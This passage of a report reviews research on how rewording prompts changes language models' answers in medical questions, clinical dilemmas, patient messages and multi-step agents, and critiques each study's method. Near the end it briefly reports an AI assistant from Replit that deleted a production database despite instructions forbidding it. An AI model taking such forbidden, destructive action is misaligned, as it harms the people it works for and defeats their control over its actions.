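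Telling a small model to play a physician can lower or raise its accuracy. The instruction reduced Phi-3 Mini's accuracy on MedQA to 26.5%, from 48.0% with the bare question, but it gave Llama 3.2 its best score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts. Hariprasad's advice against using the instruction with small models is therefore too general.

Answers can also change while accuracy stays level, as happened on the general benchmarks. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave four open systems multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tumours. Paraphrasing changed between 8% and 23% of the answers, but accuracy did not change detectably for any of the four. Changing the framing sentence as well raised the share of changed answers to 25%. The study does not report how often answers changed when the same wording was repeated,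 so some of these changes may not be due to the wording.

### Treatment choices by frontier models

Many real decisions have no agreed correct answer. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 50 clinical dilemmas of this kind, each approved by two physicians. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding in the brain. She could survive, possibly with serious lifelong disability. Her parents want all treatment to continue, while several clinicians think the procedures have become disproportionate. The model must recommend either continuing intensive care or removing the breathing tube and keeping her comfortable.

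To test rewording, the researchers used GPT-5.2 to separate each case into a neutral frame and the phrases that bear on values, such as what the patient wants. They paraphrased each of these phrases at five levels, aiming to change from 20% to 100% of the words, and put the paraphrases back into the unchanged frame. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered every version ten times at a temperature of 1. The flip rate is the share of runs in which a model's recommendation differs from its majority recommendation for the original text.

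The average flip rate was 3% when the original text was run again and stayed below 9% at every level of paraphrasing. The difference between the paraphrases and the repeat run was not statistically significant (p = 0.58). The flip rate rose to 23% when the researchers reversed the meaning of a phrase, for example by changing a patient's preference from treatment A to treatment B.

That result is weaker than it sounds because the test compares ranks. Most flip rates were probably zero with or without paraphrasing, so a few cases that flipped often would barely affect the test. A second test did find a very slight rise in flips as more words changed. But the 3% is probably a little low, because the runs that set each majority appear to be the same runs the researchers compared with it. Rewording may therefore have added anything from almost nothing to about six percentage points. The clinical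 facts kept their original wording throughout, so the result doesn't cover a switch from "high blood pressure" to "hypertension".

The 23% is a useful check that the models were reading the phrases, but the other 77% of runs kept the usual recommendation after a reversal. This may be reasonable, since the other considerations in the case stayed the same, or it may mean that the models give some of the values little weight. Chandak and colleagues used the choices in all 50 cases to estimate how much weight each decision-maker gave to four values. GPT-5.2 gave the patient's autonomy about 6% of the total weight, compared with 44% for a panel of 25 American physicians. If a model gives little weight to what the patient wants, rewording the patient's wishes will rarely change its advice.

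Chandak and colleagues also provide the best evidence here on repeatability. In January 2026 they ran the original cases ten times on each of 12 models. The typical model gave at least nine identical recommendations out of ten in 82% of the cases. GPT-5.2 did so in 80%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which they tested in July, did so in 92%. But the majority recommendations of these two OpenAI models differed in 6 of the 50 cases, so a hospital that upgraded from one to the other would have seen the advice change in those cases even if the wording stayed the same.

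The physicians disagreed with one another much more than a model's answers to the same case varied. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the physicians' votes. A model's answers were no more variable on those cases than on the others, so its consistency did not indicate that physicians would agree with it. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of the responses still recommended one of the two options. The written explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, which could help a careful reader see that the decision was close.

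Frontier models were also among the steadiest in a test on chest X-rays. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an X-ray was normal or abnormal, using four equivalent prompts modelled on different styles of documentation. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa (κ), which is 1 if the prompts always get the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. With two possible answers, two prompts disagree on at most (1 − κ)/2 of the X-rays. This gives the following upper limits for the part of the study that varied the match between image and text and the part that added irrelevant old reports.

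| Model | Disagreement, image and text varied | Disagreement, old reports added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 3% |
| Qwen VL | 10% | 10% |
| MedGemma | 17% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 | 22% | 36% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 30% | 38% |
| Janus-Pro | 48% | 38% |

Janus-Pro's 48% is close to the 50% agreement expected from two coin tosses. The open Qwen model was slightly more stable than GPT-5 and Gemini in the first part, so stability is not exclusive to the largest commercial systems. MedGemma, which Google adapted for medicine, was more stable than most of the open models but less stable than Qwen.

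The same study shows that a change of content can matter much more than a change of wording. When Restrepo and colleagues replaced a patient's text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%, because it followed the text rather than the X-ray. Adding up to five irrelevant reports, such as one on a knee, overturned at most 3% of GPT-5's correct answers, but as many as 18% of LLaVA 1.5's.

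### Tone, typing errors and gender

Patients differ in typing and tone as well as word choice. In *The Medium is the Message* (June 2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered 208 patient cases in nine ways. The cases comprised 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from Reddit. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each message three times at a temperature of 0.7. The smaller Llama model, Llama-3-8B, then labelled each answer on whether it advised managing at home, whether it advised seeing a clinician, and whether it advised a test or other medical resource.

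The researchers subtracted the changes that occurred when they reran the original message, so the table shows percentage points above that retest baseline.

| Change to the message | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or other resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Unsure language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
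| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Lower case only | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Capitals only | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The smaller effects are better evidence of a fault than the largest ones, which are the hardest to interpret because a doctor may learn something about the patient from an unsure or dramatic tone. The gender changes alter a fact, although the researchers had removed cases in which sex was medically relevant. Extra spaces contain no information about the patient, yet they still changed the advice on managing at home in an additional 6% of cases.

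Many of the changed answers recommended less care. Across all nine alterations, the models switched to recommending self-care about 4.6 percentage points more often than the baseline. Judged against clinicians' answers, which were available for 60% to 80% of the messages, wrong switches to self-care rose by about 4.1 points. Overall accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only the average score would have missed these errors.

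For most of the alterations, women were more likely than men to lose a recommendation to see a clinician, including when they needed one. With extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Gourabathina and colleagues caution that their results show the models are generally fragile, and that a particular alteration won't reliably push advice in one direction.

A separate part of their study is harder to believe. They applied seven of the alterations to 1,333 diagnostic cases, presented as ordinary descriptions or as simulated conversations, and accuracy fell by about seven percentage points. The loss was similar for every alteration, ranging from 5.2 points for exclamation marks to 9.1 for extra spaces. Most other studies, and this study's own test on patient messages, found that harmless changes leave average accuracy almost the same. Such a uniform loss might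 come from a difference in how the software handled altered and original cases, and the test would be worth repeating on current models before anyone relies on the result.

### Are people steadier than models?

A model that changes its advice because of a patient's tone may be no worse than a doctor, and testing this requires giving people the same altered cases. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) did this with 800 texts and the same three questions about care. Three people read each text, and four models (GPT-4, two Llama models and a larger Palmyra-Med) each answered it three times. The readers, described in the paper as clinicians, were 36 medical students.

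Llama-3-8B wrote the altered messages, adding expressions such as "kind of" and "maybe" to make a patient sound unsure, and "wow" and "really" for a colourful style. The researchers concluded that gender and style affected the models more than the people, based on mutual information, a measure of how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the altered one.

Mutual information is a poor measure of stability when a respondent nearly always gives the same answer, as the models did. They almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or other resource. Suppose a model says yes to 2% of cases and never changes an answer when the case is reworded. Its mutual information is only 0.14 bits, because its answers barely vary. A person who says yes to half of the cases and changes 20% of the answers scores 0.28 bits, despite being far less stable.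 The reported gap may therefore come largely from the models' uniform caution, so it doesn't establish that people are more stable.

The students' recommendations did change considerably when they read a summary of a simulated conversation instead of the original case description. GPT-4 played both doctor and patient in a conversation based on the case, then summarised what the patient had said. Students who read the summary were over 30% more likely to recommend managing at home and about 20% less likely to recommend tests or other resources. The models' average recommendations hardly changed between the two versions.

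Missing information, rather than format, probably caused this. The simulated patient revealed only what the simulated doctor asked about, so the summary could have left out a fact that made the original case look serious. Gourabathina and colleagues consider this explanation, as well as the possibility that models are better at interpreting model-written text. If facts were missing, the students were right to change their minds, and it is more worrying that the models' answers stayed steady.

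The design also makes people look less consistent than they are. To prevent recognition, no student saw two versions of the same case, so each comparison is between different people, whereas a model is compared with itself. Students often disagreed about a single text, and some of the changes between versions are just differences of opinion. Averages over many students are more reliable because individual disagreements mostly cancel out, and the large shift after summaries is one such average.

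Chandak and colleagues' physician panel has a similar limitation, because each physician answered each case once. Neither study can measure how often a doctor would change their advice if the same case were worded differently. To measure that, researchers would have to show the same doctors both versions, far enough apart in time that they forgot the first, and repeat some cases verbatim as a baseline.

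### Does wording affect treatment more than diagnosis?

A model could reach the same diagnosis from two descriptions of a patient but recommend different treatment. Harada (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, looked for this in three open models that run on a single workstation, using six invented acute care cases, such as pneumonia progressing towards sepsis. Each case developed over three stages. At every stage, the model assigned probabilities to ten diagnoses and eight actions, from giving oxygen to transferring the patient to intensive care.

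Harada compared a neutral prompt with 20 variants and used the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how far the probabilities moved. This distance is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The table shows the results under the ordinary system prompt.

| Model | Distance for diagnoses | Distance for actions | Top action changed at last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.25 | 0.36 | 47% |
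| Gemma 3 12B | 0.15 | 0.20 | 39% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.16 | 0.33 | 58% |

The actions also varied more than the diagnoses under two other system prompts, so this held in all nine combinations of model and system prompt. Depending on the combination, the top action at the last stage changed in 25% to 58% of comparisons. The average of the two distances was also larger at the last stage than at the first in all nine. The conversation carried over between stages, so an early difference could influence later stages.

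These switching rates are much higher than the flip rates for exam questions, and several features of the test help to explain why. Some variants made the situation sound more urgent or asked the model to avoid missing a severe illness, and both are reasons to act differently. The models sampled at a temperature of 0.2 and there is no retest baseline, so some of the switching may come from sampling rather than wording. The eight actions are also compatible. A patient with sepsis may need antibiotics, fluids and close monitoring within the same hour, so a change in which one ranks first needn't change the care. The ten diagnoses are more often alternatives to one another.

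Gemma's outputs were also inconsistent within a single response. At the last stage, its stated top choice matched the action it had given the highest probability only about 40% of the time. At that stage, gpt-oss failed to produce a valid response 27% of the time, and the comparison excludes those failures. Treatment advice may plausibly be less stable than diagnosis, because a small shift in perceived risk can cross the threshold for acting. But six cases and a crude list of actions are not enough to show this, and Harada warns against reading the results as evidence of clinical error.

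### From test answers to patients

The rates for small models probably don't carry over to the best current systems. Alkaeed and colleagues read off an answer letter and Hariprasad allowed ten tokens of output, so the models had no room to reason. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra always reason before answering. Restrepo and colleagues tested small and frontier models on the same reworded task, and most of the small ones were clearly less stable. But none of these studies tested Fable 5.2 or Astra, and the treatment dilemmas are the only evidence here on how frontier models handle reworded treatment decisions. Results for small models still matter to clinics that run a model on their own computers to protect patients' privacy or because they lack a reliable internet connection.

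Exam questions may be a poor test of how even an up-to-date model would handle real patients. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and lists the possible answers. But a patient may leave out the most important symptom, and different wording might then change which question the model asks next, an effect that multiple-choice tests can't measure.

A system may score well on an exam without examining the patient's case. SlideChat, one of the pathology systems, answered 74.8% of questions about tissue slides correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it. The language model it was built on got only 43.5% without the slide, close to the 40.7% from always choosing the most common letter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that about 31 points of SlideChat's score came from regularities in its training data. If a system can answer without the slide, we can infer little from the stability of its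 answers about how it would treat the evidence in a real case. The treatment dilemmas are more like medical practice, but they also offer two fixed options and no chance to ask for more information.

None of the clinical studies in this section measured harm to patients. The closest measure is the rise of about four percentage points in wrong advice to manage at home. The number of people harmed by such advice would depend on how many follow it, how urgently they need care, and whether a nurse or relative steps in.

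## Do agents that act in steps hold up when their instructions are reworded?

Some agents hold up much better than others. When researchers reworded customer service requests, most of the leading models of early 2026 solved nearly as many tasks as before. When others reworded the goals of household tasks in a text game, some small models completed only half as many as before, and synonyms caused most of the drop. An agent can go wrong in more ways than a model that answers a single question, because each action and its result become part of the prompt for the next step, but it also has more chances to correct its mistakes.

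### Where wording enters the loop

In a loop like ReAct, the prompt collects text from several writers, any of whom might have put the same thing differently.

| Text in the prompt | Writer | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | User | "cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan" |
| Worked examples | Developer | "cabinet" becomes "cupboard" |
| Tool description | Maker of the tool | "finds flights" becomes "looks up air travel" |
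| Search query | The agent itself | "heart attack treatment" becomes "myocardial infarction treatment" |
| Returned text | Website or database | "2025-01-15" becomes "Jan 15, 2025" |

The first and last examples come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Instructions, worked examples and tool descriptions are in the prompt from the start, so a tester can reword them without changing their meaning. Search queries and results only appear during the run. As in the Erlangen system that searched treatment guidelines, a different description can lead to a different search phrase and so to different passages, which means that rewording can change the content the agent receives.

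Tools add further problems. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, describe a case in which a user's typing error ended up in the name of the tool the agent tried to call, and the software crashed. They also cite Faghih and colleagues, who found that the wording of a tool's description can strongly affect which tool a model picks.

### How small effects add up

Suppose that at each step, rewording an agent's instruction has a 97% chance of leaving its action unaffected. The chance that a whole ten-step run is unaffected is then 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. Over 50 steps it falls to 22%, and some ALFWorld tasks take even an expert program that many steps. For 90% of ten-step runs to be unaffected, the chance at each step would have to be about 99%.

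This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that an agent never returns to its original course after a change. The result depends heavily on both assumptions. In each row of the table, the average chance of a change at the first step is 3%.

| Assumption | On course after ten steps |
|---|---|
| Independent steps, no recovery | 74% |
| Only one task in ten is sensitive to wording, with a 30% chance of a change at each step | 90% |
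| An agent that is off course has a 30% chance of returning at each later step | 91% |
| No recovery, and the chance of a change rises by one point per step | 46% |

Sensitivity to rewording is probably concentrated in some tasks, because the agent reads the same instruction at every step and an ambiguous phrase can mislead it repeatedly. Whether the agent can recover also depends on the task. An agent that opens the wrong cabinet can see that it is empty and try another, but one that refunds the wrong ticket may be unable to reverse the refund.

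An agent's run can change without failing. For example, two agents may check the baggage rules and the flight times in different orders and still make the same booking. Rabanser and colleagues found that even with identical prompts, agents tended to use the same kinds of action in a varying order. Comparing steps would therefore count many changes unrelated to wording, so it is better to compare results.

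*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a test in which a Qwen3-235B agent handled a series of requests for the steps of a task. When another model reworded all the requests, the agent did about as well as before if it had only the transcript to work from. It did worse when a separate program checked each request before the agent could act on it. The drop came from that program, which mistook "the major equipment acquisition" for a different equipment order. However, in a similar test the transcript-only agent scored only about 0.3 out of 1 with either wording, so it had few successes to lose.

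### The worked examples in ReAct prompts

The original ReAct prompts showed the model two solved tasks as examples of what to do. In April and May 2024, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested how much depended on those examples. In ALFWorld, they changed only the examples and kept the task and simulator the same. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved.

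| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts replaced by stock phrases with no information about the task | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 50.0% |
| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

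The last row is the most convincing because every model nearly always failed when both examples came from the wrong type of task, even though the types share up to 80% of their actions. Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct succeeds because the examples are similar to the task, and that the model is mostly imitating what is in the prompt.

The effect of synonyms is less clear. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved almost no tasks, but GPT-3.5 Instruct did slightly better than before. The two larger models, GPT-4 and Claude, were tested on only 60 tasks each. GPT-4 solved six fewer and Claude four fewer, which could easily be chance. Some of the 36 replacements also changed the meaning, such as "oven" for "microwave" and "notebook" for "book". And because the simulator kept the original names, a model that copied "cupboard" from an example would issue a command that did nothing.

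The effect of changing the thoughts depended on the model. All three GPT models did better when the examples gave the thoughts at the start instead of between the actions, which counts against ReAct's central idea. They also did about as well or better with empty thoughts. But Claude 3 Opus, the most successful of the four, lost nearly half of its successes when the thoughts were empty, so Verma and colleagues' claim that the content of the thoughts matters little is too strong.

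Yao and colleagues had described ReAct as robust to the choice of prompt, based on the six prompts whose success rates ranged from 48% to 71%. Even the worst of these beat the best run of an agent without thoughts, which reached 45%. ReAct's advantage over that agent was therefore robust, although its own success rate varied by 23 percentage points depending on the prompt. All six prompts also used examples of the same type as the task, so they did not include the change that did the most damage in 2024, and the two papers disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest.

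### From examples to training

Many agents no longer need worked examples, because developers now train models to use tools. The customer service agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested, for example, work from an instruction and a list of tools. Working without examples removes the weakness that Verma and colleagues found, but an agent can still depend on familiar wording if it was trained on only one phrasing of each task.

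Kim, Song and colleagues demonstrated this in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (November 2026). They took small Qwen 2.5 models that had learned ALFWorld through reinforcement learning, using instructions built from fixed templates such as "put a book in sidetable". They then rewrote each of 226 instructions in 29 ways, for a total of 6,554. Some versions changed only how the request was made ("could you put a book in the sidetable?"), some added a word to the object ("hardcover book"), and some replaced it with a synonym ("novel"). For comparison, they gave the same instructions to larger models that had no such training and used ReAct prompts.

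| Share of tasks solved | Original | Only the request reworded | Word added to objects | Synonyms for objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained with the method GiGPO | 95.8% | 89.2% | 86.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained with the method StraTA | 92.1% | 89.6% | 85.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3 14B, ReAct prompt | 82.1% | 77.5% | 72.9% | 31.7% |
| Mistral Small 3 24B, ReAct prompt | 80.7% | 76.5% | 72.0% | 44.2% |

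Across all the rewordings, success rates fell by 21% to 52% in relative terms, depending on the model. The trained models lost nearly all of their lead over the larger ones. A developer who tested only the original instructions would have chosen the GiGPO model, even though it solved barely one task in eight when the user used a different word for the object.

When Kim and colleagues showed the trained models the complete list of object names, the 7B models could still match nearly 80% of the synonyms to the right name. But during the game, when the target was in view, the trained agents picked it up in over 90% of cases if the instruction used its original name and in only 20% to 56% if it used a synonym.

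Kim and colleagues attribute this to the agent seeing only part of the house at a time. An agent looking for a novel that sees "book 1" can't tell whether this is the right object or whether something labelled "novel" is still in a drawer. Multiple-choice questions don't create this difficulty, so a model's stability on exam questions may not carry over to agents.

Not all of the failures are the agents' fault. A novel is a book, but a person asked for a novel might also keep looking until the drawers were empty. Some of the rewritten requests are hints or questions, such as "is the book in the sidetable yet?", to which "no" would be a reasonable answer. These caused the largest losses apart from synonyms. But synonyms also lowered scores in ScienceWorld, a text game about simple experiments. Four trained agents averaged 50.9 with the original instructions, between 50.4 and 52.2 when only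 the request changed, and 29.9 with synonyms.

### General-purpose agents

Leading commercial models have seen far more varied language than a small model trained on one game. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 of them, released between March 2024 and May 2026 and including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and the agents answered 165 of them in a ReAct-style loop. In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated airline customer and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

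They ran each task five times in its original wording, and GPT-4o wrote five rephrasings in the style of real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In τ-bench, the simulated customer kept up a matching style for the rest of the conversation. The researchers then calculated prompt robustness as

R = min(Acc_para / Acc₀, 1),

where Acc₀ is the agent's accuracy on the original tasks and Acc_para its accuracy on the rephrased ones. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

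Like other averages, this ratio misses changes that cancel out. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks in both wordings, it gets a perfect score of 1, even if the rephrasing turned 12 successes into failures and 12 failures into successes. Capping the ratio at 1 also biases scores slightly downward. If chance alone raises an agent's accuracy by 5% in one test and lowers it by 5% in the next, its scores are 1 and 0.95, so it looks slightly sensitive to wording when it isn't.

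Averages are useful for agents because their results vary a lot even when the prompt stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues measured this variation separately. If an agent solves a task in a fraction p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was modest at best for every model. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time has a consistency of 0.36, and two of its runs will disagree 32% of the time. A test that compared one original run with one rephrased run would therefore find many conflicts even if the wording made no difference.

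Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when their instructions were rephrased. Several models had marked losses on GAIA, though the newest ones generally did modestly better than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rephrasing has less effect on τ-bench because only a few sequences of tool calls make sense there, while in GAIA a slightly different reading of the question can lead to entirely different web searches. This is plausible, but if the effects of rephrasing simply accumulated with each step, losses should also be larger on GAIA's hardest questions, which take six or more steps instead of one or two, and they saw no systematic relation between robustness and difficulty.

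Faulty rephrasings may explain some of the losses on GAIA. The software removed only very short rewrites and leftover formatting. In one published example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a rephrased version names Paris, which gives away part of the solution. Other rewrites may have made the task harder by losing a detail. Because GAIA requires an almost exact match, losing an instruction about the form of the answer could turn a success into a failure.

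Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that many models handled tool faults better than rephrased instructions. How they injected the faults probably explains much of this. According to their pseudocode, the software injects a fault into 20% of calls but then retries up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so a fault reaches the agent in about 2% of its calls, while the rephrased instruction reaches it in every run.

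In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models, mostly small open ones plus OpenAI's o4-mini. Typing errors and rewordings of the request, the tools or their parameters together lowered each model's accuracy by less than five percentage points. Each of the 199 tasks requires only one correct tool call, so small effects could not build up over many steps. Accuracy fell by about 30 points on average when the first tool call always returned an error. The largest losses, about 40 points, came from misleading information about the tools, and these were worst when the right tool also had an abbreviated name. Models often picked a tool whose name suggested that it was cheap or fast, even when the description listed a higher cost.

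### Are larger models steadier?

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* concludes that larger models are no more robust to rewording than smaller ones, and are often less robust. De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (March 2026) gave seven models 19 science and mathematics problems, each in its original form and in seven variations. The variations paraphrased the problem, reordered its facts, made it longer or shorter, placed it in an academic or business setting, or added a contrast with another scenario, which the researchers admit can change the meaning. Although the title refers to agentic AI, the models had no tools and took no actions.

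The researchers scored each solution by how similar its embedding was to that of a reference solution. A response counted as stable if its score differed by less than 0.05 from the score for the original problem. The smaller Qwen 3 model had the highest share of stable responses, 79.6%. But comparing models within the three families that included two sizes does not support the headline claim.

| Family | Stable responses, smaller → larger model | Average change in score, smaller → larger model |
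|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (30 → 235 billion parameters) | 79.6% → 69.7% | 0.049 → 0.072 |
| Hermes 4 (70 → 405 billion) | 50.7% → 67.1% | 0.086 → 0.109 |
| gpt-oss (20 → 120 billion) | 27.0% → 64.5% | 0.211 → 0.143 |

The larger Qwen 3 model was less stable than the smaller one on both measures. The larger gpt-oss model was more stable on both, and for Hermes the result depended on the measure. None of the three pairs appears in the paper's list of statistically significant differences.

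Similarity to a reference text is also a weak measure of whether an answer changed, because it can miss a small but decisive difference, such as 30 seconds instead of 3. A model that gives the same right answer in a different style could count as unstable. Consistently poor solutions also count as stable, and the most stable model averaged only 0.514, compared with 0.667 for the smaller Hermes model. Each model answered each version once, at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers included the unchanged version to show how much scores vary by chance, but they did not subtract that variation from either measure, so some of the measured instability comes from random sampling.

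Other studies mostly found the opposite, that larger models are steadier. *Same Question, Different Answers* found this to be generally true of Qwen 3 models. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, the 7B model lost a smaller share of its successes than the 1.5B model under all four training methods, and the 24B Mistral model lost the smallest share of all. Rabanser and colleagues found that robustness generally improved with size, but that smaller models were often at least as repeatable, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. This could explain some of the disagreement, since a test that runs each wording only once can't separate robustness from repeatability. Larger models are probably steadier under rewording on average, but training matters too, so a buyer can't infer stability from size alone.

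### Reliability and autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents need to be more reliable the more they do without a person. A programmer usually reads a coding assistant's proposed change before using it, so an inconsistent suggestion is merely annoying. But nobody is there to stop a mistake when a customer service agent issues a refund by itself. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

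If an agent is right 90% of the time and a reviewer catches four out of five of its errors, errors get through in 2% of cases. Without the reviewer, the agent would have to be right 98% of the time to do as well. Reviewers may catch fewer of the errors that come from wording, because they see only one version of the request and one result, and can't tell from these that another phrasing would have led to a different decision.

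Rabanser and colleagues argue that this problem disappears only when models get close to perfect accuracy. Below that, two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. A company can send certain kinds of task to its staff if an agent always fails on them, but it has to check everything if the agent fails on different tasks each time.

The harm a mistake could do matters as much as autonomy. An agent that sorts holiday photos can work alone with modest reliability, but one that can delete records must be much more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this. They suggest that tests with reworded instructions could have revealed whether the ban would hold. Such tests are sensible, but they shouldn't be scored by an average. An agent that obeyed the ban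 in 99% of its runs would have an excellent score, yet a company that ran it 1,000 times a day could expect about ten violations each day.

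## Why does the wording change the answer?

A language model computes its answer from the exact tokens in the prompt, and ordinary training doesn't require two texts with the same meaning to lead to the same answer. When two answers are nearly tied, a small shift can change which one the model gives. The cause of the shift in a particular case is harder to identify. Controlled experiments show that models can learn to respond to sentence patterns instead of meaning, and that a single token in the written reasoning can change the conclusion. There is fair evidence that common wording works better than rare wording, but common wording is usually simpler too, which may explain some of the difference. Models may also treat the wording as a clue to who is asking, though this is still mostly conjecture.

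### Close decisions

In the main phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token of each text. Training treats two texts with the same meaning as separate examples and never compares the model's predictions for them. The predictions should differ in some ways, since a text that mentions a "myocardial infarction" probably continues in a different style from one that mentions a "heart attack". The model has to learn that the choice of term affects the style but not the treatment, and how well it learns this depends on the training text.

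Suppose a model gives surgery a probability of 52% and radiation 48%. The log-odds of surgery, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two, are ln(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08. If rewording the case lowers the log-odds by 0.2, to −0.12, the probability of surgery falls to 1/(1 + e^0.12), or about 47%. With greedy decoding, the model switches from always recommending surgery to always recommending radiation. If the model had started at 95% for surgery, with log-odds of 2.94, the same shift would lower the probability to 94% and leave the recommendation unchanged.

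How often rewording reverses an answer therefore depends on how many decisions are close and how far the wording moves them. This fits the moral dilemmas described earlier, in which Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer far more often when choosing between men and women than when choosing between people and pets.

Not every change comes from a near-tie. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked four open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters to rate their agreement with political statements from 1 to 7. They ran each wording 30 times to separate the effect of wording from random variation. In Gemma-3-4B, ratings differed by 0.42 points between runs of the same wording. Changing a verb such as "request" to "make a request for" typically moved the rating by 0.63 points, and rewriting a statement in the form "It is the vaccination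 certificate that organizers should be able to request" moved it by 1.23. The second rewrite arguably changes the meaning a little, because it suggests a contrast with some other document, but the first hardly does.

### Common and rare wording

One proposed cause is that models handle a phrasing better if they have met similar phrasings often in training. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, found early support for this. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a prompt of n tokens it is

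exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pₜ),

where pₜ is the probability the model gave to token t after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Over a wide range of tasks, prompts with lower perplexity tended to work better.

*Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct test, in which GPT-4o-mini rewrote each GSM8K problem ten times with common words and ten times with rare ones. The researchers scored each version by the geometric mean of its words' frequencies and selected the highest- and lowest-scoring versions of each problem. They kept a problem only if three annotators agreed that both had the same meaning as the original, which left 738 pairs.

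| Model | Accuracy, rare wording | Accuracy, common wording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 88.8% |

All three models gained about eight points, which is substantial, but frequency may not be the reason. The instructions asked for "less common, more complex words" in one set and "more common, simpler words" in the other, so the test can't separate the effect of common wording from that of simple wording. The frequencies also came from public word lists, not from the models' training text. And the scores are oddly low for GSM8K. *Same Question, Different Answers* reports that even Qwen 3 with 1.7 billion parameters got 83.1% on the original wording. Something in the rewriting, prompting or scoring may have lowered both sets of scores.

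*FreqBLiMP* (2026) varies word frequency more carefully, using pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. For one kind of passive sentence, seven models on average gave the grammatical version the higher probability 80.4% of the time when the words were frequent and 65.8% when they were very rare. For sentences with causative verbs, the figure stayed at 74%. The effect of rare words therefore depends on the rest of the sentence.

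Models may have memorised benchmark questions, but that can't fully explain why rewording changes their answers. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that two models with 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 percentage points on science questions after paraphrasing, which memorisation could explain, but some paraphrases also turned wrong answers into right ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* makes the same argument from changes it found in both directions. *Say It Another Way* (2025) also found both gains and losses. Switching between active and passive voice lowered Gemma-3-12B's accuracy in abstract algebra by nearly 12%, while synonyms raised it in econometrics by 5.6%. Results for single subjects may be partly chance, but they don't support a simple rule that rewording makes questions harder.

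### Sentence patterns in place of meaning

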